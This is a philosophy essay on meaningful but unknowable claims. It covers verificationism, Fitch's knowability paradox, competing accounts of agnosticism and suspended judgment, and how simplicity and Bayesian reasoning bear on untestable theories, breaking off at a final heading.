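# What to believe when a claim is meaningful but cannot be known: agnosticism and practical reasons for belief

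## Which claims are meaningful but cannot be known?

Some factual claims are meaningful and may be true, but nobody can find out whether they are. The existence of God is the usual candidate, but there are others in history, astronomy, mathematics and the study of minds. Philosophers have long disputed whether a person should affirm such a claim, deny it or stay neutral, and whether it is ever right to decide on anything besides evidence. In the seventeenth century the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God on the basis of what the believer stands to gain. A century later, Immanuel Kant based his argument on what morality requires. The English mathematician William Clifford held in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and the American philosopher William James replied in 1896 that some choices cannot wait for evidence. The dispute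 continues and now extends well beyond religion.

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, which is more than hoping that it is true, finding it likely or using it as a working assumption. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true, such as an observation, a witness's report or a proof, and it gives a person an epistemic reason for belief. A practical reason for belief is that holding the belief would be good, useful or morally required. A clear scan gives a patient an epistemic reason to believe that she will recover. If optimism speeds recovery, she also has a practical reason, though philosophers disagree about whether practical reasons count in favour of believing. Unless a stronger or weaker sense is stated, a claim is unknowable if nobody in our position could come to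 know whether it is true.

### Five examples

The claim that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died is meaningful, but we cannot know whether it is true. Nobody counted them, the Romans burned his body, and no surviving evidence would let a historian work out the number.

A galaxy that has moved beyond the reach of all observation still exists. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, and if a galaxy is far enough away, the light it emits today will never reach us. Our telescopes still receive old light from some of these galaxies, but that light cannot show what has happened to them since they emitted it.

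One possible example is the claim that God exists, in the sense of an all-powerful, all-knowing and good creator of the world. People disagree about whether this can be known, since many believers and many atheists think they know the answer.

One candidate is the claim that the continuum hypothesis is true. Two infinite collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Georg Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the points on a line, and that there are more points. His hypothesis states that no collection of points has a size strictly between the two. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither refute the hypothesis nor prove it.

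One example is the claim that another being has experiences. We can watch a bat, a newborn child or a neighbour and record what happens in their brains, but whether they feel anything is a further question. If one of them does, only that being has the feeling.

### Are untestable claims meaningful at all?

A verificationist would dismiss some of these questions as meaningless. Verificationism is the view that a factual claim has meaning only if some observation could bear on it. The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, used it against metaphysics, and the Oxford philosopher A. J. Ayer gave it its best-known English statement in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer saw that exposing a bad argument for a claim does not show the claim to be false, so he challenged whether metaphysical claims had any meaning. On his view, a sentence states nothing if no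 possible observation would count for or against it and it is not true by virtue of the meanings of its words.

Ayer reasoned that if "God" names something beyond all possible experience, then "God exists" is neither true nor false. On this view, believers who assert it, atheists who deny it and agnostics who think it possible but undecided are all mistaken, because they treat it as a claim that could be true or false.

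Ayer allowed that a claim could be meaningful even if nobody had made the relevant observation. In 1936 no rocket could carry a person around the moon, yet he counted "there are mountains on the farther side of the moon" as meaningful because he knew what one would have to see there. Claims about Caesar's hairs and the vanished galaxy also pass this test, since a barber on the spot could have counted the hairs and an astronomer in the right place could see the galaxy.

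The criterion was hard to state exactly. If a claim has meaning only when observations could prove it, then "arsenic is poisonous" is meaningless, because it covers indefinitely many cases and no finite set of observations proves it. If observations must instead be able to refute the claim, then "there is at least one red swan" is meaningless, because no number of white and black swans rules out a red one somewhere, as *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, points out. Allowing either proof or refutation still excludes "for every question, there is an answer", along with claims about electrons, which physicists infer from what they observe but cannot deduce from it.

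Ayer therefore adopted a weaker criterion, on which a statement S is factual if one can deduce some observation from S together with other premises, but not from those premises alone. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this criterion excludes nothing. If S is "the Absolute is lazy", a parody of the metaphysics Ayer wanted to eliminate, the extra premise can be "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red". Together they entail "this is red", which the extra premise alone does not. Any other sentence passes in the same way, with the extra premise "if S, then O" for some observation O.

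In the second edition, of 1946, Ayer restricted the extra premises. A statement is now directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails a further one that they do not entail by themselves. It is indirectly verifiable if it yields such directly verifiable results with the help of premises that are themselves analytic (true by virtue of meaning) or already shown to be verifiable. The American logician Alonzo Church demolished this version in a review of 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* sets out the argument, which needs only three observation statements, O1, O2 and O3, none of which follows from the others. Take any sentence S, however senseless, and build the compound C:

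(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

C and O1 together entail O3, because O1 rules out the left-hand option and the right-hand one includes O3. O1 alone does not entail O3, so C is directly verifiable and may serve as a premise. C and S together entail O2, because S rules out the right-hand option and the left-hand one includes O2. If C alone does not entail O2, S passes the test. If C alone does entail O2, then so does each option separately, including "O3 and not-S". Since O3 alone does not entail O2, the inference needs not-S, so not-S counts as directly verifiable. Either S or its negation passes the test, and a sentence is meaningful if its negation is.

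Critics also ask whether the principle meets its own test. "A factual claim has meaning only if some observation could bear on it" does not look like a report of observations, and it is hardly true by the ordinary meaning of its words. Ayer answered by offering the principle "not as an empirical hypothesis, but as a definition" (quoted in Stanfield 2013). That avoids the contradiction, but a definition fixes how its author will use the word "meaningful", so a theologian who uses the word differently has made no mistake.

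The verification principle worked worst for claims about other minds. Ayer took anyone's "I am in pain", including his own, to be about a feeling, but he took his own claim that someone else was in pain to be about that person's observable behaviour. He later acknowledged that this was inconsistent. Someone who knows how a bat behaves can still wonder whether it feels anything, so the question is not about its behaviour.

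Ayer still believed that meaning and evidence are closely connected, but thought that a sound criterion would have to wait for a sound theory of how evidence confirms claims. No such criterion has won agreement. It is still useful to ask a speaker what would be different if the claim were true. Someone who says that the Absolute is lazy has trouble answering, while someone who says that the galaxy still exists can answer because "galaxy" and "exists" mean the same as they do in cases that astronomers can check. People can understand a claim from its parts even when they have no way to test the whole.

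### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

We need a reason to call a meaningful claim unknowable, and even careful thinkers have got this wrong. In *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that sight is the only sense that reaches the stars, so the only inquiries we can make about them are those that reduce to visual observation. He concluded that we can hope to learn their shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but never by any means their chemical composition. He thought their true average temperatures were also unknowable.

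The evidence against Comte was already in print. According to *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010), the German optician Joseph Fraunhofer had by 1823 published studies of the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight and found that the spectra of bright stars differ from one another. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched a pair of these dark lines to the bright lines that sodium gives off in the laboratory, and inferred that the sun contains sodium. With the chemist Robert Bunsen he showed that each element has its own pattern of lines. Kirchhoff soon added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium to the list for the sun. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of some fifty stars. They correctly identified sodium, magnesium, hydrogen, calcium and iron in Aldebaran, but also reported four other elements there because they misread some lines. Measuring how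 much of each element a star contains became possible only about a century after Comte's verdict, because it needed atomic theory that did not yet exist.

Comte was right that nineteenth-century astronomers could study the stars only through their light, and spectroscopy uses nothing else. His mistake was to assume that he knew everything light could reveal. A claim is unknowable only if no method anyone might ever devise could settle it, and the failure of current methods is weak evidence for that. Comte partly recognized this. He warned that it would be rash to draw the limits of knowledge too precisely, and he advised suspending judgment completely wherever it is unclear whether a question can be answered. But he did not think the chemistry of the stars was such a case.

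### A proof that some truths are unknowable

A much stronger argument does not depend on guesses about future instruments. The American logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, having taken it from an anonymous referee's report of 1945. Sixty years after the report, researchers identified the referee as Alonzo Church, who had also refuted Ayer's criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the full proof.

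Let p be a truth that nobody ever knows. Write Kp for "somebody, at some time, knows that p", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Then the conjunction p ∧ ¬Kp ("p, and nobody ever knows that p") is true. Could anybody know it?

1. Suppose somebody does: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Whoever knows a conjunction knows each part. So somebody knows p, and somebody knows that nobody ever knows p: Kp ∧ K¬Kp.
3. Whatever anyone knows is true. So the second part holds, and nobody ever knows p: Kp ∧ ¬Kp.
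4. This is a contradiction, so the supposition is false: ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
5. The reasoning so far used no facts about the world, and what logic alone proves is necessary. So, necessarily, nobody knows the conjunction.
6. What is necessarily false is impossible. So nobody could know the conjunction, although it is true.

For example, suppose nobody ever learns whether Caesar had an even number of hairs. Then one of two statements is true: "the number was even and nobody ever knows that it was", or "the number was odd and nobody ever knows that it was". Whichever is true, no possible being could know it. So if every truth can be known, every truth is known. This is a serious problem for verificationists who hold that all truths can be verified, since hardly anyone thinks that every truth is known by somebody at some time. A theist may think so, believing that God knows every truth, and then the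 proof is a problem only if K is limited to finite knowers.

Church himself doubted step 2. He wrote that a person might believe a conjunction without believing its parts, since "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024), in *Unknowable Truths*, think this doubt keeps the original proof from being decisive. They still reject the view that every truth is knowable, partly because of an argument that doesn't use step 2. Suppose that no thinker who ever lives exceeds a certain level of sophistication. Some truths about how the basic constituents of the world are arranged will be so detailed that they entail that no thinker exceeds this level. But only a thinker above that level could know them, so if anyone knew such a truth, it would be false.

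Other critics change the logic. Intuitionists, who take their rules from a school of mathematics that equates truth with the possibility of proof, do not allow the step from "not not-p" to p. They can therefore accept the proof without concluding that every truth is known. But they must still accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is not the case. Nobody ever knows whether the number of hairs on Caesar's head was even, so it would follow that the number was not even and also that it was not not-even, which is a contradiction. Intuitionists avoid this by declining to say that there are undecided claims, and saying only that not every claim is decided. That may be tolerable in mathematics, but it is hard to accept about Caesar's hair.

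Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that what is true in our actual situation need only be knowable from some other possible situation, just as we may know in this world what would have happened in another. Timothy Williamson objected that a thinker in a merely possible situation seems to have no way to single out ours. Neil Tennant and Michael Dummett would instead limit the principle that every truth is knowable. Tennant applies it only to claims that someone could know without contradiction. Dummett restricts it to claims of a basic form. Opponents call such limits arbitrary, and others have built related paradoxes that appear to get around them. Under either limit, the conjunction p ∧ ¬Kp need not be knowable, which is the main point here. Philosophers do not agree on where the proof fails, if it does.

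Even if we accept Fitch's proof in full, it establishes only that unknowable truths exist, and leaves open whether any of them concern God or the feelings of bats. The proof shows that nobody could know the conjunction "p, and nobody knows that p", but p by itself may be ordinary, like the number of hairs on a living head that nobody bothers to count. Tennant makes this point when he distinguishes unknowability that comes from logical structure alone from unknowability that comes from the subject matter.

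### Four conditions

The word "unknowable" thus covers several situations, and each needs its own argument. A claim may simply not be known yet, and a method for testing it may be a few decades away. In 1835, for example, no one knew that the sun contains sodium.

A claim may be unknowable for creatures like us because of where we are, when we live or what senses we have. Caesar's hairs and the lost galaxy are examples. A patient barber could have counted the hairs, and any inhabitants of the galaxy would know the claim about it. The grounds for calling such claims unknowable are physical, and as good as the physics. In the galaxy's case, they assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. If it slowed enough, the galaxy's light could reach us. Another being's experiences fit here too, if they fit anywhere, because that being has access to them that outsiders lack. Many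 people would say they know their neighbours feel pain, and become unsure only with creatures less like themselves.

Being unknowable in principle is a much stronger condition, since it excludes every possible knower. Fitch's conjunctions meet it if his proof is sound. If God exists, that fact is probably knowable in principle, since an all-powerful creator could presumably make itself known. If God does not exist, it is far less clear how anyone could know this, so whether the question can be settled may depend on the answer.

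Finally, there may be no fact to know. If one of Caesar's hairs was half out of its root as he fell, there may be no answer to whether he had an even or odd number of hairs. Some philosophers and mathematicians think the continuum hypothesis also has no truth value, because the axioms leave it open and nothing else could make it true or false. Others hold that sets exist independently of our axioms, so the hypothesis is either true or false, and better axioms might reveal which. Set theorists do argue for such axioms. In the galaxy case, either the believer or the disbeliever is right, even if neither will ever find out. If there is no fact about the continuum hypothesis, both are mistaken, and so is a neutral person who is waiting for the answer.

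## What does it mean to be agnostic about a claim?

The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley invented the word "agnostic" in 1869, after joining the Metaphysical Society, a London club where churchmen, philosophers and scientists debated religion. In his essay *Agnosticism* (1889), he recalls that most of his fellow members were "-ists of one sort or another" and that he felt out of place without a label of his own. They were sure they had solved the problem of existence, while he was sure he had not. He therefore named himself in contrast to the Gnostics of the early Church, who claimed to know a great deal about the things he did not know. *The Origin of the Word Agnostic*, by Young, reports a different account from another member, R. H. Hutton, who said that Huxley first used the word at a party before the Society existed, and took it from the altar to "the Unknown God" that St Paul mentions.

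Huxley's account of agnosticism changed over time. In a contribution to *The Agnostic Annual* (1884) he wrote that nobody should claim to know or believe anything without scientific grounds. Five years later he described agnosticism as a method, not a creed, and gave a weaker rule: "do not pretend that conclusions are certain which are not demonstrated or demonstrable". The later rule allows a person to believe in God without scientific grounds if she does not call the belief certain, whereas the 1884 rule forbids her to profess it at all. Huxley also used the word outside religion, and counted historians' neutrality about the origin of the Homeric poems as agnosticism.

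Huxley also wavered on whether anyone could answer the great questions. In his 1889 essay *Agnosticism*, he reported a "pretty strong conviction" that the problem of existence was insoluble. But in *Agnosticism and Christianity*, from the same year, he wrote that he did not much care to call anything "unknowable". Many topics were beyond his own faculties, but he did not know whether they were beyond everyone else's. Comte, by contrast, had claimed that no one could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, which spectroscopy later revealed.

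Huxley's rule about what to claim does not tell us what state of mind an agnostic is in, and a person can be neutral without accepting it. The Australian philosopher Graham Oppy makes this point in a paper also titled *Agnosticism*. He is certain that he had Weetbix for breakfast, because he remembers it, but he cannot demonstrate it. He therefore breaks Huxley's rule, and he could still be neutral about God.

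### Why lacking a belief is not enough

Being agnostic about a claim takes more than neither believing nor disbelieving it, though that is the simplest definition. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman points out that cavemen had no belief either way about whether physicists would one day detect the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. They were not agnostic about it, because they could not have understood the question. Understanding the claim is not enough either. Most people understand the claim that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they have no stance on it until somebody raises it.

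Perhaps an agnostic must also have thought about the matter, but thinking about it and having no belief is not enough. Friedman asks her readers whether her mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees at once that he has no idea and suspends judgment. Another starts to think about it, but the plumber arrives and he forgets the question. Both have considered the question and neither has a belief, but only the first is agnostic.

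Friedman argues that being agnostic about a claim means having a distinct attitude towards it, not just holding back from belief for a good reason, such as a lack of evidence. Friedman imagines a man who is agnostic about whether Martians exist because there is no way to find out. Then NASA announces that it has developed a test, though the results are not in. The man has lost his reason for being neutral, but he is as neutral as before. One could reply that he now has a new reason, namely that the results are still to come. In a second version, NASA announces that Martians exist, and the man, who has been agnostic for years, accepts that he has no reason left but is slow to give up his neutrality. He is still agnostic, and since all he has lost is a reason, whatever makes him agnostic now was there before the announcement. On Friedman's view, someone who is agnostic about whether God exists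 does have an opinion on the question, "a (roughly) neutral one".

### When the agnostic thinks nobody can find out

Friedman treats agnosticism and suspended judgment as the same state. In 2013 she described it as a settled state in which a person stops deliberating, at least for a time, but *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) ties it to inquiry instead. McGrath quotes her argument in *Being Neutral*. A person with too little evidence should not believe the claim, but she can meet that demand by simply not believing it, so she needs another reason to adopt a neutral attitude. Friedman argues that the attitude helps the person come to know the answer, because suspending judgment means having the question open for inquiry with that aim, and having an aim helps people achieve it. On this account a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is in this inquiring state of mind. She need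 not be doing anything about it at the moment, just as a detective still has a case open while he sleeps.

The account fits the man who is waiting for NASA's results. It does not fit a historian who has looked into whether the number of hairs on Caesar's head was even and concluded that no evidence survives. She has no opinion on the question and does not aim to answer it, because she thinks nobody can. Friedman has to say either that the historian is still inquiring or that she is not suspending judgment. Archer (2019), in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, objects that a person can reasonably suspend judgment on a question she is not trying to answer. The objection is especially serious for unknowable claims, since on Friedman's account the people who best understood why nobody could know them would be unable to be agnostic about them.

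Friedman's defenders might reply that the historian would still like to know. McGrath answers that wishing or hoping to know something is not the same as aiming to know it. Friedman's defenders could also say that the account covers only suspended judgment and that the historian is neutral in some other way, but then we need an account of that kind of neutrality.

In *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, Archer argues that a believer affirms a claim, a disbeliever denies it and an agnostic questions it. Questioning is the right response when someone has competently considered her evidence and it establishes neither that the claim is true nor that it is false. She can therefore be agnostic whether or not she wants to go on looking. Archer also argues that inquiry does not require agnosticism, because people look into things they already believe in order to know them or to become completely certain.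 He thinks practical considerations can be reasons to stay agnostic, but never reasons to believe. The weak point of his account is the word "questioning", which is an odd description of someone who is no longer looking for an answer.

McGrath thinks philosophers have failed to distinguish three ways of being neutral about a claim. To suspend judgment is to put it off, aiming to judge later or when some condition holds. To inquire is to aim to know the answer. To be agnostic, in his sense, is to have a level of confidence in the claim that is too low for belief and too high for disbelief. Other philosophers represent the agnostic's confidence by a range of probabilities.

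His examples show that a person can have reason to be in one of these states without having reason to be in the other. A patient has some spots on her skin that are probably harmless, as earlier ones were, but the results of a definitive test will be back in a few days. She has a good reason to put off judgment, but the coming test is no reason to be less confident now than her evidence allows. In another case, someone holds the only document that bears on whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, and an official is about to destroy it. The document makes it about 50 per cent likely that the leader did. She should have middling confidence that the leader ordered it, but she has no reason to put off judgment, because her evidence will never be better.

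The historian can therefore be agnostic without inquiring. She can even suspend judgment, if she resolves to judge should any evidence turn up. But McGrath defines agnosticism as a degree of confidence, and he admits that some people may have no degree of confidence in a claim. A student who reads a question about neurotransmitters in a neuroscience textbook on the first day might feel silly having any level of confidence in an answer. Someone who thinks no evidence could ever bear on a question might feel the same.

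*Committing to Indecision* (Wagner 2024) defends an account of agnosticism centred on unanswerable questions. Wagner describes two people who ask what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has read several theories, is convinced by none and keeps looking. Agnes, a physicist in her late seventies, has worked on the question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it. Both are undecided, but Uriah merely has no opinion yet, while Agnes has committed to her indecision as the result of her inquiry and closed the question without answering it. Wagner calls Agnes's attitude agnostic suspension. A juror who resolves not to make up her mind until all the witnesses have spoken also suspends judgment, but she does so to keep the question open.

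Agnes can still change her mind. If she hears that a sceptical colleague has come to accept a new theory, she may go back to being merely undecided and start inquiring again. Wagner also says that an agnostic needs one justification for being undecided and another for closing the question. Being undecided is justified when no answer has enough evidence behind it, and closing the question is justified when further inquiry would be a waste of effort. A person can have one justification without the other. Comte was right to have no view about what the stars contain, because he had no good evidence for any particular view, but he was wrong to close the question.

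Other philosophers deny that agnosticism is a separate attitude. According to Archer's summary, Thomas Raleigh reduces it to a belief about one's own state of knowledge, and Michal Masny reduces it to a belief about one's own beliefs together with an intention. Raleigh's approach counts the historian as agnostic, since "I cannot tell whether the number was even" is a belief about the historian's own knowledge. Masny's approach excludes the historian if the required intention is to reach a verdict one day.

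A belief about what one can know is not enough to make someone agnostic. Some religious people, known as fideists, believe that God exists and that no inquiry could ever settle the matter. So an account that reduces agnosticism to a belief about what one can know must also mention the absence of belief about the claim itself, or the agnostic's awareness of that absence. Friedman, Archer, McGrath and Wagner can all explain that fideists are not agnostics because they have taken a side.

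### What else an agnostic thinks

All the agnostics described so far would answer "can't say" if asked whether the claim is true. *The Varieties of Agnosticism* (Ferrari and Incurvati, 2021) builds its account on this answer. A person who gives it sincerely has considered the question and has committed herself to taking neither side. A caveman asked about the Higgs boson is not agnostic, because he would not understand the question. A person so afraid of spiders that she refuses to think about their eyesight is not agnostic either, because she would change the subject instead of considering the question.

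Some agnostics have never looked into the question and do not care to. Ferrari and Incurvati divide those who have looked into it by whether they think further inquiry will settle it. Optimistic agnostics think it will, pessimistic agnostics think it won't, and hesitant agnostics are agnostic about that too. Pessimists disagree about whether there is a fact that nobody can discover or no fact at all.

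Almost everyone who considers whether Caesar had an even or odd number of hairs should be a pessimist, because no new evidence is coming. Most pessimists will still say that the number was one or the other. Someone who denies this would have to think either that some hair was only half attached, or that there are no facts about the past beyond the traces it has left.

Some mathematicians, following Gödel, hold that every unambiguous mathematical question can be decided. They are agnostic about the continuum hypothesis because nobody has proved or refuted it, but they expect an answer. The set theorist Joel Hamkins argues that no new axiom will provide one. Set theorists have worked with mathematical worlds in which the hypothesis holds and others in which it fails, so he thinks they would reject any axiom that settled the question, because it would conflict with their experience of one kind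 of world or the other. He concludes that the hypothesis is neither true nor false. Neither he nor the mathematicians who follow Gödel would choose between true and false, but only the latter have a reason to look for an axiom that settles the question.

Ferrari and Incurvati say that whether Hamkins is an agnostic depends on which answers the questioner allows. He is agnostic if the only answers are "true" and "false", since he gives neither, but not if "neither true nor false" is also allowed, since that is his answer. Friedman would not call him agnostic. In her view, someone who thinks there is no fact about whether a man of borderline height is tall has not suspended judgment on whether the man is tall. Her usage is clearer here, since Hamkins rejects both options rather than being undecided between them.

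### Must everyone be neutral?

Oppy's *Weak Agnosticism Defended* distinguishes strong agnosticism about God, on which every reasonable person ought to suspend judgment, from weak agnosticism, on which a reasonable person may. Some writers use "strong agnosticism" for a different view, that nobody can find out whether God exists. Oppy doubts that an agnostic can hold that view. God, if real, could let people know, so someone who is undecided about God's existence should also be undecided about whether God has told anybody. This supports Huxley's reluctance to call anything unknowable over his conviction that the problem was insoluble.

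Oppy's best case for the strong view starts from evidence that believers and unbelievers both accept, which excludes scripture and religious experience. Even if something created the universe, nothing in the shared evidence shows that it could do everything, as opposed to just enough to make a universe. It might be good, indifferent or malicious. There might also be several creators, or none. If the evidence favours no hypothesis over its rivals, we should suspend judgment on all of them. The fact that God is only one of many hypotheses does not justify disbelief. Each ticket in a large lottery is very unlikely to win, but anyone who believed that each one would lose would have to conclude that no ticket wins.

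Oppy thinks this case proves too much, because shared evidence also fails to rule out that the world began five minutes ago or that nobody else has a mind. By the same reasoning, we ought to suspend judgment on those questions too, and hardly anyone thinks we should. A strong agnostic could answer that reasonable people reject hypotheses that would make them very special, such as being the only person with a mind. But no evidence supports this principle about what is reasonable, and if the strong agnostic relies on it, a theist or an atheist may rely on another, such as a preference for simple explanations. So the rule that we should be neutral when the evidence is balanced is wrong if "evidence" means only what everyone accepts. If evidence includes what each person reasonably takes for granted, the rule is right, but it does not make everyone neutral.

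Oppy therefore settles for the weak view, and defends it with the American philosopher Gilbert Harman's principle that a person may keep a view until she has a positive reason to give it up. Huw Price objected that the principle is too generous. Someone who has always believed in Ralph, the Great One, and then meets people who believe in Stella instead cannot defend his faith by pointing out how long he has held it. Oppy replies that the believer needs only an explanation that satisfies him of how the others went wrong. This low standard protects the agnostic from the charge of being unreasonable, but it protects the followers of Ralph and Stella too.

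The case for strong agnosticism is stronger for some claims than for others. It is convincing for the claim that Caesar had an even number of hairs, since nothing people reasonably take for granted favours even over odd, and anyone who believed the claim would be guessing. Applied to a neighbour's pain, strong agnosticism amounts to a scepticism that few can take seriously. Whether the existence of God is more like the hairs or the pain depends on whether anything besides shared observation, such as simplicity or explanatory power, can count in favour of a claim that nobody can test.

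## Can there be reasons to think an untestable claim true?

No test can show whether the vanished galaxy still exists, but there are good reasons to think it does. Observations and experiments strongly support the laws that govern matter and light, and those laws imply that a galaxy goes on existing after it has moved out of our reach. Anyone who denies this needs an extra law that makes matter disappear once its light can no longer reach the Earth. So evidence can support a claim even if no test could ever decide it.

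The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a version of this argument in his essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, eventually nothing that happens to the photon can affect us. If it disappeared at that point, energy would not be conserved, and the timing of its disappearance would depend on where we are. Yudkowsky distinguishes the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible". The photon's continued existence is implied by the known laws of physics, so anyone who believes those laws should believe in it. A collision with a speck of dust would be additional, and believing in it would take a separate reason, because the laws leave it open.

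In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky's example of an untestable claim that we should reject is that the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. Nobody will ever be able to check this, but known physics makes it extremely improbable.

Such questions can have practical consequences. A spaceship might leave to found a colony so far away that the colonists could never send a message back. Whether the journey is worth making for their sake depends on whether they will still exist once we have lost contact with them.

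### Theories that predict the same observations

One reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that the conservation of energy is only a generalization from what people have observed. If matter did vanish beyond our reach, the law would be false there and nobody would notice. Theory A, on which the known laws hold everywhere, predicts exactly the same observations as theory B, on which they hold only within our reach and whatever leaves it vanishes.

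Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a person's credences, shows what follows. For two theories and a piece of evidence E, it can take this form:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

P(A) is the person's credence in A before she learns E, P(A | E) is her credence afterwards, and P(E | A) is how probable E would be if A were true. Suppose she initially thinks A is three times as likely as B. If E is four times as probable on A as on B, learning E multiplies her odds by four, from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1. If E is equally probable on both, her odds stay at 3 to 1. Since every possible observation is as probable on A as on B, no number of observations will change her odds.

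Observations can nevertheless raise her confidence that the galaxy exists. Suppose she also considers a theory C, whose predictions differ from those of A and B, and that only A implies that the galaxy still exists. She starts with a credence of 0.375 in A, 0.125 in B and 0.5 in C. Then astronomers observe something that C rules out. Her credence in C drops to 0, and her credences in A and B rise in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. Her confidence that the galaxy exists has doubled, although the odds between A and B are still 3 to 1.

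Tests can therefore eliminate C, but only her starting odds favour A over B. How to set those odds when nothing favours either side is a further problem. In the galaxy's case, most people think something does favour A, and the usual candidates are simplicity, explanatory power and coherence.

### Simplicity, explanation and coherence

Yudkowsky relies on simplicity, which he measures with Solomonoff induction. This formal theory of prediction equates a theory's complexity with the length of the shortest computer program that would simulate the world it describes. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the theory's starting probability. If theory B needs ten more digits than A to specify when things vanish, A starts out 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as probable. The measure ignores how much memory the program uses, so extra laws make a theory less probable but extra galaxies do not. Yudkowsky approves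 of this because the universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought, and a rule against large universes would have been wrong every time.

Probability theory supports part of this preference. The claim that the known laws hold and the photon hit a speck of dust cannot be more probable than the claim that the laws hold. But this gives no reason to prefer A to B, because B contradicts A instead of adding to it. Total probability is also limited, so a person who considers infinitely many theories must give very little probability to almost all of the very long ones, but that does not tell her how to compare two particular theories. Program length also depends on the programming language, and in a language with a short command for "vanish beyond the Earth's reach", B might be the shorter theory. Calling that language contrived relies on a judgment about which descriptions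 are natural, and program length was supposed to replace such judgments.

A better argument is that nobody can do without such a preference. Consider theory D, on which the known laws hold until midnight tonight and then change. Every observation so far fits D as well as it fits A. Tomorrow's observations will distinguish them, but today only the starting odds favour A, and anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow is relying on those odds. Someone who assumes that the laws will still hold tomorrow, but refuses to assume that they hold in the galaxy, needs to explain the difference.

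Explanatory power is harder to assess, because Bayes' rule already accounts for some of it. A theory can explain the evidence well by making it probable, in which case P(E | A) is high. If a good explanation has to do more than this, for instance by giving a satisfying account of why things happen, we need a reason to think that satisfying accounts tend to be true. Explanatory theories also tend to make bolder claims, so there are more ways for them to be false. Coherence has a similar limitation, because claims can fit together without being true, as they do in a novel. A claim that fits with well-supported beliefs can still share their support, as the claim about the galaxy does.

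These considerations affect the other examples differently. A neighbour's brain is very similar to one's own, so a theory on which only one's own brain produces feelings has to make an exception for a single person, much as theory B makes an exception for the Earth's surroundings. The argument is weaker for a bat because its brain is less like ours. No simple or explanatory theory favours an even number of hairs on Caesar's head over an odd number.

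The case of God is disputed because no well-tested law implies that God exists. Some theists argue that a creator would explain why there are laws at all, and that one being of unlimited power is a simple hypothesis. Critics reply that a mind able to plan a universe would be complex, and that we could just as well accept the laws without further explanation. Neither side has a measure of simplicity that the other accepts.

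### Van Fraassen's objections

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often use inference to the best explanation in science and everyday life, but they disagree about its exact form and whether it is a good way to reason. Its best-known critic is Bas van Fraassen. He thinks that simplicity and explanatory power are reasons to use a theory and not signs that it is true. A simple theory is easier to work with, and an explanatory one answers the questions we happen to ask. Scientists can therefore accept a theory, in the sense of working within it, while believing only what it implies about observable things.

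Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if we could see it from a suitable position, so his doubts concern electrons more than galaxies. But a stricter sceptic could apply the same reasoning to theories A and B, and believe only that the known laws hold within our reach. Both theories imply this claim, so it is at least as probable as either of them.

*Naturalistic Metaphysics and the Parity Thesis* (2025) applies a similar objection to metaphysics. Once the empirical facts are fixed, only considerations such as simplicity can decide between metaphysical theories, and these are plausibly no guide to truth. By contrast, the extraordinary experimental success of quantum mechanics may justify believing it without any account of what the world is fundamentally like.

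A realist, who thinks that successful theories are at least roughly true, can reply that van Fraassen also goes beyond the evidence, because he prefers A to D when he trusts a theory's predictions about what nobody has yet observed. Van Fraassen can answer that people need to predict the future but do not need beliefs about electrons, so the risk of error is worth taking for predictions but not for electrons. But that is a practical reason for treating the two differently, and it is not evidence that beliefs about electrons are more likely to be false.

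Van Fraassen's other objection is that the best available explanation may come from a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven et al. 1997), which he co-wrote, argues that we can choose only among explanations somebody has thought of. Even if the best of all possible explanations were usually true, we would need a further premise to conclude that the best one we have thought of is true. In the nineteenth century, for example, Lord Kelvin suggested that atoms were vortices. However well his theory compared with its rivals, nobody had yet thought of quantum mechanics.

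*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén) distinguishes philosophers who reformulate inference to the best explanation to meet this objection from those who think the objection is mistaken. In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey (2024) reformulates the inference so that a person may infer the best explanation only if she already has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Scientists can therefore use it only fairly late in an inquiry. Other defenders say that the inference always included the supposedly missing premise, that the true explanation is probably on the list, since nobody would infer the best explanation without believing this.

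Realists add that background knowledge often narrows the list of possible explanations. A doctor who considers four diseases may know that almost nothing else causes those symptoms. But scientists reached much of their background knowledge by inferring the best explanation in earlier cases. The realists' reply is strong where tests have since confirmed those inferences, but much weaker in a field where nobody has been able to test anything for decades.

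### Strings, the multiverse and evidence from outside

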